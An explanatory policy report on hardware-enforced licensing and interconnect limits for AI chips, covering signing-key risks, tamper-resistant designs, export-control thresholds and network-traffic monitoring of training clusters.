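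Backup servers protect against some failures. NVIDIA's license server documentation describes regular checks of whether the service and its database respond, whether the machine is running low on processor capacity, memory or disk space, and how many customer requests fail. If a check shows a problem, another server can take over. A chip issuer could do the same, but each backup server would need access to a signing key, which would give thieves another target.

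The destruction of the issuer's private key would be worse than an outage. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would use up their remaining licenses and stop. An update with a new public key could restore chips that use Petrie's firmware design, and lawful operators would have good reason to install it. Chips with security blocks would never work again, because their public key is fixed. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations and storing the keys in specialized hardware.

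A firmware update is much less effective against a stolen key, because a smuggler who had the key would refuse the update and the chips would keep accepting forged licenses.

If each of ten equal batches of chips had its own key, the theft or destruction of one key would affect only a tenth of the chips. But the issuer would have ten keys to protect, and would be more likely to lose at least one.

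### Requiring several signatures

Petrie also suggests that each license could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* parties each hold a key, and a license is valid if any *k* of them sign it. A thief needs *k* keys to forge a license. Licensing stops if *n* − *k* + 1 keys are lost, because only *k* − 1 remain.

With nine holders and a two-thirds rule, *k* is six. A thief would have to steal six keys, while losing four would leave only five and stop all licensing. If all nine signatures were required, a thief would have to steal every key, but losing any one would disable the chips.

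The same trade-off applies to outages. Suppose each holder's server is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. A single issuer would be unavailable about 88 hours a year. The six-of-nine group would be unavailable about 38 seconds a year, because at least four servers would have to be down at once. If all nine had to sign, the group would be unavailable about 32 days a year. The holders might use the same software or network and fail together, so 38 seconds is optimistic.

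Refusing to sign has the same effect as losing a key. Under the six-of-nine rule, any four holders could shut down every chip by withholding their signatures.

Requiring each security block to check six separate signatures would also raise the number of signatures needed for daily renewal of the example cluster from 100 million to 600 million. With a threshold signature, the holders jointly compute one signature that the chip checks with one public key. This would keep the chip's circuit simple, but the holders would have to cooperate on every license.

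### What commercial licensing shows

Intel On Demand is the closest precedent for a signed license that the hardware itself checks. It unlocks extra circuits in server processors, such as one that speeds up the movement of data. Intel offers a one-time license that activates a feature and a pay-per-use service that meters consumption. According to a Linux patch by Intel engineer David Box, the customer first stores a key in the processor's internal memory, then loads a token that the hardware verifies with that key. The feature becomes available after the processor is switched off and on again.

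The precedent is weaker for renewal because a one-time license never needs renewing, and a processor without it still does its ordinary work. The program also appears to be ending. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a report that Intel is discontinuing it, and notes that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025.

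NVIDIA's virtual GPU software works more like a license that runs out. It lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one physical machine, share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a server when it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine used for AI and other computing works at full capability for 20 minutes if it can't get a license, or for seven days by default if it has one but loses contact with the server. After that, the software reduces computing performance to an idle level until a license arrives.

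An earlier version of NVIDIA's virtual GPU software reduced performance in stages. The *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16 says that after 20 minutes without a license, the software limited graphics to 15 frames per second and slowed programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, it limited graphics to three frames per second and stopped CUDA.

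NVIDIA's support pages show how paying customers can end up without a license. They don't say how often it happens, but each of these problems could also affect licenses for chips:

- The server refuses a license if its clock and the customer's differ by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA says a common cause is a machine that fails to adjust for daylight saving time.
- Licenses borrowed on the last day of a customer's subscription may fail to renew. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* advises customers to borrow them at least one day earlier.
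- New versions of the software can't get licenses from some older license servers until the customer upgrades the server.
- If a virtual machine loses power without shutting down properly, its license stays reserved for seven days. NVIDIA (2025) warns that frequent shutdowns of this kind can use up all of a customer's licenses, and recommends shorter borrowing periods.

The comparison with NVIDIA does not hold for security. The license covers NVIDIA's software, not every use of the chip, and for some products NVIDIA relies only on the customer's contract. Unlicensed use only costs the company revenue, so it can let a disconnected customer continue for a week. In that time, the example cluster could perform at least twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

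Expired digital certificates show how suddenly a fail-secure check can disable working systems. A certificate is a signed file that authenticates a public key until a set date. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software left millions of customers of the British operator O2 without mobile data for most of a day. In May 2019, Mozilla's Firefox browser disabled add-ons that had worked the day before because a certificate Mozilla used to approve them had expired. Copies of the browser checked their add-ons about once a day, at different times, so some users noticed the problem hours after others.

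In both cases, one expired certificate affected many users, whereas chip licenses can expire on different dates. Petrie's chips also check licenses against a stored public key that has no expiry date. A designer could make stolen keys less useful by adding an expiring certificate for the issuer's key, but if nobody replaced the certificate in time, every chip could stop accepting new licenses at the same time.

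## Protecting the license check from tampering

A license check has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Most security features on data center hardware protect an owner or a paying customer from outsiders. With a license check, the operator may want to remove the safeguard and can work on the chip in private for months.

### What the chip has to guarantee

Whatever the design, four things must be true:

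1. The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has approved.
2. Older approved firmware, which may lack the license check or contain a known flaw, stays blocked.
3. The chip's records of spent licenses and used allowance can't go back to an earlier state.
4. Nobody can remove the halt and keep the chip's useful functions.

The third guarantee depends on the secure counters and memory described earlier. The fourth depends on where the designer puts the check. If a single switch halts the chip, the whole scheme depends on that switch. Petrie suggests in his 2024 firmware design that the check be tied to operations the chip must perform often, but he leaves the details to the manufacturer. Later designs build the check into circuits the chip needs for computing, or put it on the path that all the chip's data must take.

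These guarantees don't have to hold on every chip. At the rates used earlier, 100 unlicensed chips would take about eight years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10,000 would take 29 days. Petrie's goal for his 2025 design is therefore to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A firmware flaw is especially serious at that scale because, once it has been exploited on one chip, exploiting it on the next takes almost no extra work, whereas physical tampering has to be repeated on each chip.

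Operators also need a guarantee against misuse of the mechanism. According to Petrie's 2025 paper, it must not become a way to shut down lawful chips, leak their data or alter their results.

### Three levels of adversary

CNAS says the defenses a chip needs depend on whether its surroundings are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. In minimally adversarial surroundings, operators make little effort to get around the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* addresses the covert and open cases. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an open one is willing to cheat even if others find out.

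A company under domestic law would normally tamper with the license check in secret. It would have to involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report the tampering. However, dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception over emissions tests. A state that had signed a treaty might also cheat in secret, perhaps with hundreds of specialists. If it broke the treaty openly, it could assign thousands.

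These levels describe how much an adversary fears being caught. Ansari instead sorts adversaries by their resources, into commercial actors, well-funded non-government groups, and nation-states. Both distinctions matter for smugglers. They hide their chips from the authorities, so inspectors are unlikely to see signs of tampering, and the risk of leaving such signs would not deter them. In that respect they behave like open adversaries, but most have far less money and expertise than a state.

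### Secure boot and rollback protection

Petrie's 2024 design relies on protections that many chips already have. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature each time the chip starts, which protects the license check and the issuer's public key.

The manufacturer signed all the earlier firmware versions, so a chip that checks only the signature would still run them. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, which the chip stores in secure memory and can only raise. Suppose version 7 is the first with a license check. Once the minimum is 7, the chip won't start with versions 1 to 6. If someone finds a flaw in version 7, the manufacturer can release version 8 and tell owners to raise the minimum to 8.

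An owner who ignores that instruction can keep running version 7 indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends thorough testing before each release, and an attestation from each chip that its minimum firmware version has gone up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a stronger measure, in which each license states the oldest firmware version that may use it. If licenses lasted a week and owners had none stored, they would have to update within a week. This works only while the old firmware still enforces licenses, so withholding them would have no effect on a chip if the flaw in version 7 let its operator skip the check.

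The factory can set the minimum version on new chips, but somebody has to install the update on chips already in use. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making the warranty or favorable treatment for future purchases depend on installing it. Smugglers would have no reason to comply, so the update would probably never reach the chips they already hold.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. In the best case, manufacturers could deploy it within a year, and a more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. He thought the work would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because a license check doesn't need to detect what the chip is doing. He warned that the estimates were rough, since the details of AI chips aren't public.

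Later papers still treat the firmware check as a proposal. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said only that such firmware "may be possible" on existing accelerators. Petrie, in his own 2025 paper, called it the fastest route to an off-switch but warned that sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure. In April 2026, two years after the firmware proposal, Ansari listed hardware-enforced licensing among mechanisms that had no working prototype.

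### What current chips already have

NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a component called the CEC that authenticates the firmware before the GPU can start. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation, which lets the chip stop trusting a signing key. Ansari, drawing on RAND's 2024 report, writes that the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and can produce signed attestations. Going by these descriptions, the chip has the main features that the firmware design needs.

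Other companies use similar features. CNAS says that chips from AMD, Apple and Intel have many of the necessary functions, and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers. The iPhone is perhaps the closest comparison, because its hardware stops the owner from installing unauthorized apps.

These features offer weak physical security. According to the RAND report, the H100's protections were meant for clouds where several customers share hardware, and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar point about NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. NVIDIA doesn't claim that Confidential Computing can withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

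Experience with older protections is also a reason for caution. Intel's SGX creates a protected area inside a processor that even the machine's operating system is not supposed to be able to read. Ansari cites a series of SGX vulnerabilities as evidence that such protection is hard to maintain. Intel had strong commercial reasons to get SGX right, and outside researchers could buy the processors and test them. A license check hasn't yet had that kind of scrutiny.

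### Security blocks throughout the chip

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with the thousands of security blocks described earlier. Each block does a small job that the chip needs, so disabling a whole block would also disable part of the chip.

In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this. Suppose someone has a 99% chance of overcoming any one block without damaging the chip, and the chip has 1,000 blocks. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of overcoming all of them is:

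**0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000**

An attacker might not need to get past every block. The paper says in one place that they would, and in another that a majority would be enough. Which is correct depends on whether the chip can do useful work with some of its parts missing. Petrie recommends that auditors examine the layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes through several blocks.

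He also proposes placing the security circuits beside the logic they control, so that changing one risks damaging the other. Each block could hold several copies of its allowance counter and run its checks at random times. A sensor could clear the allowance if it detected interference.

The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, and engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

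**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%**

Using the same number of blocks, 10⁴ per chip, would explain why Petrie's count of past licenses, discussed earlier, is ten times too high. His footnote states 10³, but its total of 36 × 10¹² licenses requires 10⁴.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small cryptographic circuit against physical measurement and interference takes extra space, power and design work. If this protection made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of the chip. A designer who wanted to stay at 0.5% could fit only 2,000 blocks.

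A shared flaw is a more basic problem than size. The one-in-23,000 figure holds only if defeating one block doesn't help an attacker defeat the next. Identical blocks share any design mistakes, so an error in the signature circuit, or a mathematical breakthrough against the signature method, could defeat them all at once. Petrie's mix of block types reduces this risk, especially if some use cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers, but the manufacturer must then design and verify several circuits instead of one.

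The manufacturer, or anyone with influence over it, could also undermine the blocks. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. Ansari considers a hidden change at the design or factory stage the most serious threat from a nation-state. Altering finished chips one by one is impractical even for a government, whereas a change at the factory would affect a whole production run.

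Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret, non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion, which could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. To stop it, the blocks would have to keep the cost of unlocking each chip above $100,000, even after the project had learned from unlocking the first few hundred.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a broader proposal by Petrie, Aarne and others, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The design has two main parts. A Guarantee Processor monitors the AI chip and checks that it follows a set of rules, which could include having a current license. A Secure Enclosure surrounds both the chip and the Guarantee Processor and protects them from physical tampering.

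The Guarantee Processor could be part of the AI chip, a separate chip beside it, or a replacement for an existing component. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favors replacing the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the data center, because another company could supply a modified version. In an arrangement the paper calls an interlock, all data and instructions would have to pass through the Guarantee Processor, which could then cut off the AI chip without relying on the chip to disable itself.

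The interlock would encrypt data before it left the enclosure. By the paper's rough estimate, encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast NVLink connections would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its main memory would take about 11%. This favors enclosing the memory along with the chip, because data that stays inside needs less protection.

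The main reason to use a separate processor is that it is easier to trust. It can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Countries that distrust each other could install Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers and compare their results. But according to the paper, using several processors might make it easier for a compromised one to sabotage the chip.

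The enclosure could respond to tampering in two ways:

- **A tamper-evident enclosure** shows that someone has opened or altered it. It could use seals and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and probably wouldn't need a battery.
- **A tamper-responsive enclosure** acts when its sensors detect interference. It can erase the chip's secret keys or permanently disable the chip, for example by changing thousands of one-time memory cells on which the chip depends. It needs a battery so that the sensors keep working when the power is off.

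Tamper evidence relies on inspections, but inspectors don't have to see every chip. Suppose an operator has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors check 300 at random. If the seals always reveal tampering, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the operator has altered only 100 chips, the chance drops to 26%, but 100 chips could do only a hundredth of the work of 10,000.

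A tamper-responsive enclosure can respond to tampering without an inspector, but a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. Someone who found a way to trigger the enclosure remotely could also use it as a weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the Guarantee Processor, so that no message or firmware update could trigger it.

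Both kinds of enclosure complicate cooling and repairs. A modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid cooling that removes it must not give attackers a way in. Repairs are difficult because an enclosure should ideally stay sealed. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 training run described earlier. At that run's rate of hardware problems, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about ten a year, although some wouldn't require a repair. Designers could include spare chips in each enclosure or seal each accelerator separately. With separate enclosures, defeating one would free only one chip, but they would take longer to design.

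### What each design could resist

The table applies CNAS's three levels to the designs, on the assumption that manufacturers build each one as its papers describe. This assumption does not apply to the firmware's reliance on existing features.

| Design | Minimal | Covert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **License check in firmware** | Yes, once the chip has the new firmware | Partly, with attestations and inspections | No, if the adversary can carry out physical attacks at scale |
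| **Security blocks** | Yes | Probably, if the finished chips match the audited design | Possibly, by making each chip too costly to unlock |
| **FlexHEG, tamper-evident** | Yes | Yes, with random inspections | No, because evidence doesn't stop the chip from working |
| **FlexHEG, tamper-responsive** | Yes | Yes | Partly; a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures |

CNAS proposes moving through these levels one at a time, starting with firmware and then using tamper-evident hardware where inspections are possible. Full tamper-proofing would be a goal for later generations.

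Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to ensure that misuse of nuclear facilities leaves signs inspectors can find, rather than making misuse impossible. Ansari thinks a protected chip should likewise leave evidence if a state tampers with it, and should make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and non-government groups.

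This standard suits a country that admits inspectors but not smuggled chips, the problem that first led to licensing. Inspectors can't examine a chip they can't find, so its license check has to keep working without them. That makes the middle stage of CNAS's plan less useful against smugglers than against companies with known data centers. The firmware version might still stop smugglers who lack the skill or equipment to get around it, and the security blocks are meant to stop those with much larger budgets.

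### Designs, prototypes and independent tests

The first two designs have been published only as proposals that rely on existing components. Secure boot is in commercial use, and engineers have built compact signature circuits, but the papers don't report an AI chip that combines them into a working license check. Even if each component works separately, an attacker might still be able to bypass the connections between them.

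The flexHEG project has gone slightly further, with the power-measurement prototype mentioned earlier. The prototype tests one source of information for a Guarantee Processor, but not the halt or the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes red-teaming (security testing by outside attackers) in its list of future work.

The strongest independent evidence for enclosures comes from small security processors, such as those that protect cryptographic keys. The paper found four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest of the four security levels in the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly defeated any of them, but researchers had broken an older IBM model. The paper concludes that states can probably overcome the best current enclosures, but says the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost matters more for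 a compute cap than whether a laboratory can open one device.

Success with small processors may also not carry over to AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes combining tamper protection with the demands of modern accelerators, especially affordably and at scale, as an unsolved problem, and says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop that included hardware security researchers, also list protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

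Petrie wants independent auditors and red teams to examine the firmware design, because manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security. CNAS recommends that the US government start with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. The contest could begin before anyone agreed to introduce licenses, and would show how far the firmware version could rely on existing hardware for protection.

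### Feasibility ratings and lead times

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering, not fundamental research. Mechanisms that require research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype, while for speculative ones there is no clear way to build them. Several mechanisms appear more than once in the table because their rating depends on the version.

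| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Currently deployable** | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative users; basic power monitoring; trade data analysis | Physical inspection | Cloud account restrictions; export controls; legal licensing and reporting rules; limits on chipmaking equipment |
| **Near-term** | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; power monitoring specific to AI; software-based location checks; chip registries | Attestation using existing commercial features | Cluster size limits enforced outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
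| **Requires R&D** | On-chip metering; tamper-resistant location checks | Protected workload reports; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEG claims; attestation that resists state attackers | Embedded off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| **Speculative** | None | Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Interconnect limits enforced by the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

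The third row contains every part of a full on-chip licensing scheme: the meter, the off-switch and hardware enforcement of the license. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Ansari didn't rate a firmware license check separately. Attestation that uses existing commercial features is rated near-term, so a basic firmware check may be closer to use than the hardware designs in the third row.

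New hardware takes years to reach customers, and more years to replace what they already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding new security circuits to all the leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers start work. Ansari cites a similar CNAS estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, including 4 for widespread deployment.

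Adding components to existing accelerators could be faster. The flexHEG paper outlines an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million. It would need 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10 to 40 to design the Guarantee Processor, plus further work on the rules and software. If the parts were easy to integrate, deployment could begin in two to four years, or between 2027 and 2029 for a project that started when the paper appeared in April 2025. The target was to have the system ready by 2027, in time for a large wave of data center construction.

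These delays affect how much of the world's computing a license could control. If manufacturers added security blocks to every new chip, the chips they had already sold would still work without licenses. Ansari also warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. If manufacturers in other countries caught up before the secure chips became common, buyers could get chips without a license check.

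## Limits on how chips are connected

An interconnect limit lets every chip run at full speed all day and restricts only the data it can exchange with other chips. The chip needs no meter or license renewals.

### Why training depends on fast links

Developers can split a model across chips so that each chip holds some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The chips then have to pass intermediate results to one another many times within each training step. Developers can also split the data among groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model, in which case the groups exchange updates only at the end of the step. Large runs usually split the model within a group, where links are very fast, and exchange updates between groups over a slower network.

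An interconnect limit puts the slow link between the groups, where it delays the exchange of updates. The delay depends on a simple division:

**transfer time = size of the update ÷ speed of the link**

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and its update uses two bytes per parameter, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Sending the update takes 6.7 seconds over a link that carries 300 GB per second in each direction. Over a link capped at 1 GB per second, the figure in the US government's 2023 request for ideas, it takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

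Suppose the example cluster of 100,000 chips consists of about 390 groups of 256. Each group takes 20 seconds to process its share of a step, the normal step time that Salpekar and colleagues reported, and then waits at least 2,000 seconds while it sends its update. The chips would work only 1% of the time, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years instead of 29 days. One group working alone would need 31 years, so joining 390 of them would make the run only about four times as fast.

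### Fixed sets and connection lists

In RAND's "fixed set," the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and each chip can exchange data at high speed only with named partners in the same pod. Ansari notes that the H100's NVLink already provides the fast links inside a pod, but that the restriction on traffic leaving the pod doesn't exist yet. O'Gara and colleagues would protect the arrangement with a hardware root of trust, a secure component that the chip's other security checks rely on. The chips would check for modified firmware or extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they found either.

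A more flexible version gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it can exchange data with. The chip checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Only a regulator or another trusted body can change the limit, and the chips check periodically for changes. An owner approved for a larger cluster could then keep the same hardware, and a regulator could shrink a cluster already in use.

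Limiting the number of partners each chip can communicate with doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. Chips can combine their updates by passing partial sums around a ring, in which each chip communicates only with its two neighbors. A hundred thousand chips could form a single ring under a limit of two partners per chip.

To prevent this, every chip in a group would need the same closed list. If chip A can communicate with chip B, and B with C, then all three must be on one list and on no other. At 16 bytes per identity, a list of 256 chips takes up only about 4 kilobytes, and the regulator could sign it the same way as a license. Each list would also need a version number, since an operator whose limit had been lowered might otherwise reload an older list.

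O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a regulator could change limits or lists remotely without creating a weakness that an operator with moderate resources could exploit. Permanently fixed limits or lists avoid that risk but can't be adapted to a new rule or a new owner.

### Setting the ceiling

A pod can't be completely sealed, because its operator has to load data, save results and answer users. The designer must therefore choose how much traffic may leave the pod, and small differences in how that limit is worded can have large effects. If the limit is 1 GB per second for the whole pod, the example update takes 33 minutes to leave. If it is 1 GB per second for each of the 256 chips, the pod can divide the update among them and send it in about eight seconds. The run would then take about 40 days, compared with eight years under the whole-pod limit.

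The ceiling can apply to just incoming or just outgoing traffic, as the government's 2023 example allowed. Each group of chips has to send its own update and receive the combined one, so slowing either transfer delays the next training step. A ceiling on only outgoing traffic would still let the operator load data and models quickly.

Nobody has published a convincing figure for the bandwidth ceiling. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* describes a research proposal for bandwidth limits that also leaves the best value to further research.

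### The chip, the switch or the software

Cluster management software is the easiest place to check how chips are connected. O'Gara and colleagues mention three NVIDIA tools that already give operators detailed information about their clusters. For an operator who wants to comply, a report from one of these might be enough. But the operator controls the software and might be able to alter it easily. Data centers also combine equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools, so a regulator would have to make the same rule work across many combinations.

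A network switch, which forwards data between machines, is harder to alter than a program but has less information about the cluster, because it receives information only about the devices plugged directly into it. A server's main processor likewise has information about its own connections but may have none about the rest of the network. If an operator joined two permitted clusters through additional equipment, each switch could still detect only the expected number of direct connections. Limits in switches could also disrupt scientific computing and other work unrelated to AI.

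Enforcement in the chip has the same problem, since a chip can't detect the whole cluster either. To get around this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip encrypt everything it sends over its links, so that only chips with the right key could decrypt it. Whoever issued the keys could cap the size of the group by limiting how many chips received them, and no device would need a map of the network.

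The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, but its NVLink ports would probably need similar ones. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to add them, because encrypted links would also stop a thief from copying a model as it moved between chips. The flexHEG team roughly estimates that the NVLink encryption would use about 3% of an H100's computing power. A less demanding option is for chips to challenge each other to prove their identity at random moments, but the data sent between challenges would be unprotected.

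### Bridges between groups

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could defeat an interconnect limit by compromising only a few devices, which could then carry combined updates between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate.

In the example, altering one chip in each group would give the group a 300 GB-per-second link to the outside. The update would leave in 6.7 seconds, and the run would take about 39 days. The operator would need to alter about 390 of the 100,000 chips. Petrie's security blocks are meant to make each chip cost more than $100,000 to unlock. At $100,000 per chip, altering 390 chips would cost $39 million, whereas removing a license check from all 100,000 would cost $10 billion. An interconnect limit therefore needs either much stronger protection for each chip than a license does, or inspections that can find a small number of altered chips.

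Operators might also send data through an ordinary server processor, using the chip's PCIe connection instead of its direct links to other chips. This would slow training, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to PCIe connections to slow it further. The delay would also affect honest users, who load data over the same connection.

### Replacing broken chips

Fixed groups of chips don't suit the way large clusters are maintained. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run, a group of 256 chips would have about 35 hardware problems a year, and the 390 groups together would have about 37 a day. Some of these would need only a restart or a new cable, but if dead chips could never be replaced, every group would shrink over its lifetime.

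To replace failed chips, the manufacturer could include spares in each pod, but only until the spares ran out. Operators could also return whole pods for repair, but each failure would then idle hundreds of working chips. With a signed connection list, the regulator could replace the broken chip's identity with that of the new chip. The remaining chips would have to reject the old list. Otherwise, an operator could report a healthy chip as broken, receive a replacement and use both.

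O'Gara and colleagues list secure chip replacement as an unsolved research question. Replacement is easier with per-chip licenses, because the new chip needs only its own license and the other chips don't have to recognize it.

### The effect on inference

Inference (using a trained model to produce answers) needs far fewer links between chips than training does. The chips serving one copy of a model have to communicate quickly with each other, but separate copies can answer different users without exchanging anything. A provider could spread its customers across hundreds of fixed sets of chips with little loss of speed, as long as each copy fit inside one set.

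Text answers take up very little bandwidth. If a group of chips produced a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second and sent four bytes for each, it would use 4 megabytes (MB) per second, or 0.4% of a 1 GB per second ceiling. Images and video would use much more. The ceiling would also slow anyone trying to steal the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes to copy out of the group at 1 GB per second, and 28 hours at 10 MB per second.

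Interconnect limits restrict inference only lightly, which helps ordinary companies but leaves a gap for a regulator who worries about how people use models. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways around training thresholds. One way is to shift computation from training to deployment by having a finished model do more work on each problem. An interconnect limit wouldn't restrict this if the model ran inside a permitted group of chips.

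### The interconnect threshold in US export rules

The United States has used link speed to decide which chips need an export license, but it has never required a chip to enforce a limit after sale. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip came under the strictest controls only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the data-exchange threshold as 600 GB per second, totaled across all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions. Traffic to volatile memory, the chip's working memory, didn't count.

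According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a lower tier with a looser test covered chips that could do at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 GB per second. These chips faced only anti-terrorism controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security applied to exports to countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

The strict controls covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid them by slowing a chip's links without slowing its arithmetic. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that NVIDIA legally designed chips for China to stay below the interconnect threshold. The Bureau concluded that some chips outside the original controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it removed the interconnect test a year later.

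The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule instead used "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Any data center chip scoring 4,800 or more came under the strictest controls. NVIDIA's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. A version with the same processing speed but slower links to other chips could stay below the 2022 threshold, but not the 2023 one.

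The new rule also used "performance density," the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to address buyers who might combine many smaller chips. A chip with a score of only 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. A 250-square-millimeter chip with that score has a density of 6.4, so a buyer couldn't avoid the controls by ordering three of them instead of one chip three times as fast.

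The separate controls on supercomputers still depended on how chips were connected. When asked about its definition, the Bureau explained that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores working in parallel in one location over a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers connected over long distances through the internet don't qualify. The definition therefore covers a conventional training cluster but not a group of small sites, far apart, that train a model together.

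The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the US government told NVIDIA that exporting the H20, a chip it sold in China, violated these supercomputer controls.

Later accounts differ on whether link speed is still an export criterion. An August letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) listed link speed among four measures that the Bureau "already uses today" to control AI chips. That conflicts with CSET's account of the 2023 thresholds, unless the committee meant requirements that the Bureau had imposed on particular products. A January 2026 change described in Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* again left link speed out. It allows case-by-case review of some direct exports to China if the chip has a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Memory bandwidth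 is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, so limiting it doesn't restrict how chips work together.

The 2022 threshold applied to the link speed built into each chip, and a buyer could still connect as many of the slower chips as it wanted. A fixed set would leave links within the set at full speed and restrict connections beyond it.

### What network traffic can show

A regulator could also measure traffic between chips without restricting it. The revoked 2023 executive order used link speed as one criterion for which clusters had to be reported. Ansari notes that the order's threshold covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB per second).

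Conventional training produces a recognizable traffic pattern because chips repeatedly compute and then exchange updates. If each group in the example exchanged its 2,000 GB update every 20 seconds, its outgoing traffic would average 100 GB per second for weeks. An inference service sends much less, and its traffic rises and falls with demand. O'Gara and colleagues add that communication patterns can reveal how developers have divided the model among the chips. Switches could collect these measurements, and encryption would hide the messages' contents but not necessarily their size or timing.

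Traffic volume alone can't identify the model or reliably give its size. An observer who saw 2,000 GB per step might infer 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each, but 4 trillion parameters at half a byte each would produce the same traffic. Some scientific simulations also exchange data at regular intervals. A switch between servers misses any traffic that travels directly between chips in the same server.

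Ansari reports the best test result, in which classifiers trained on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, along with the processor and memory activity of individual machines, so the result doesn't show how well network traffic would work alone.

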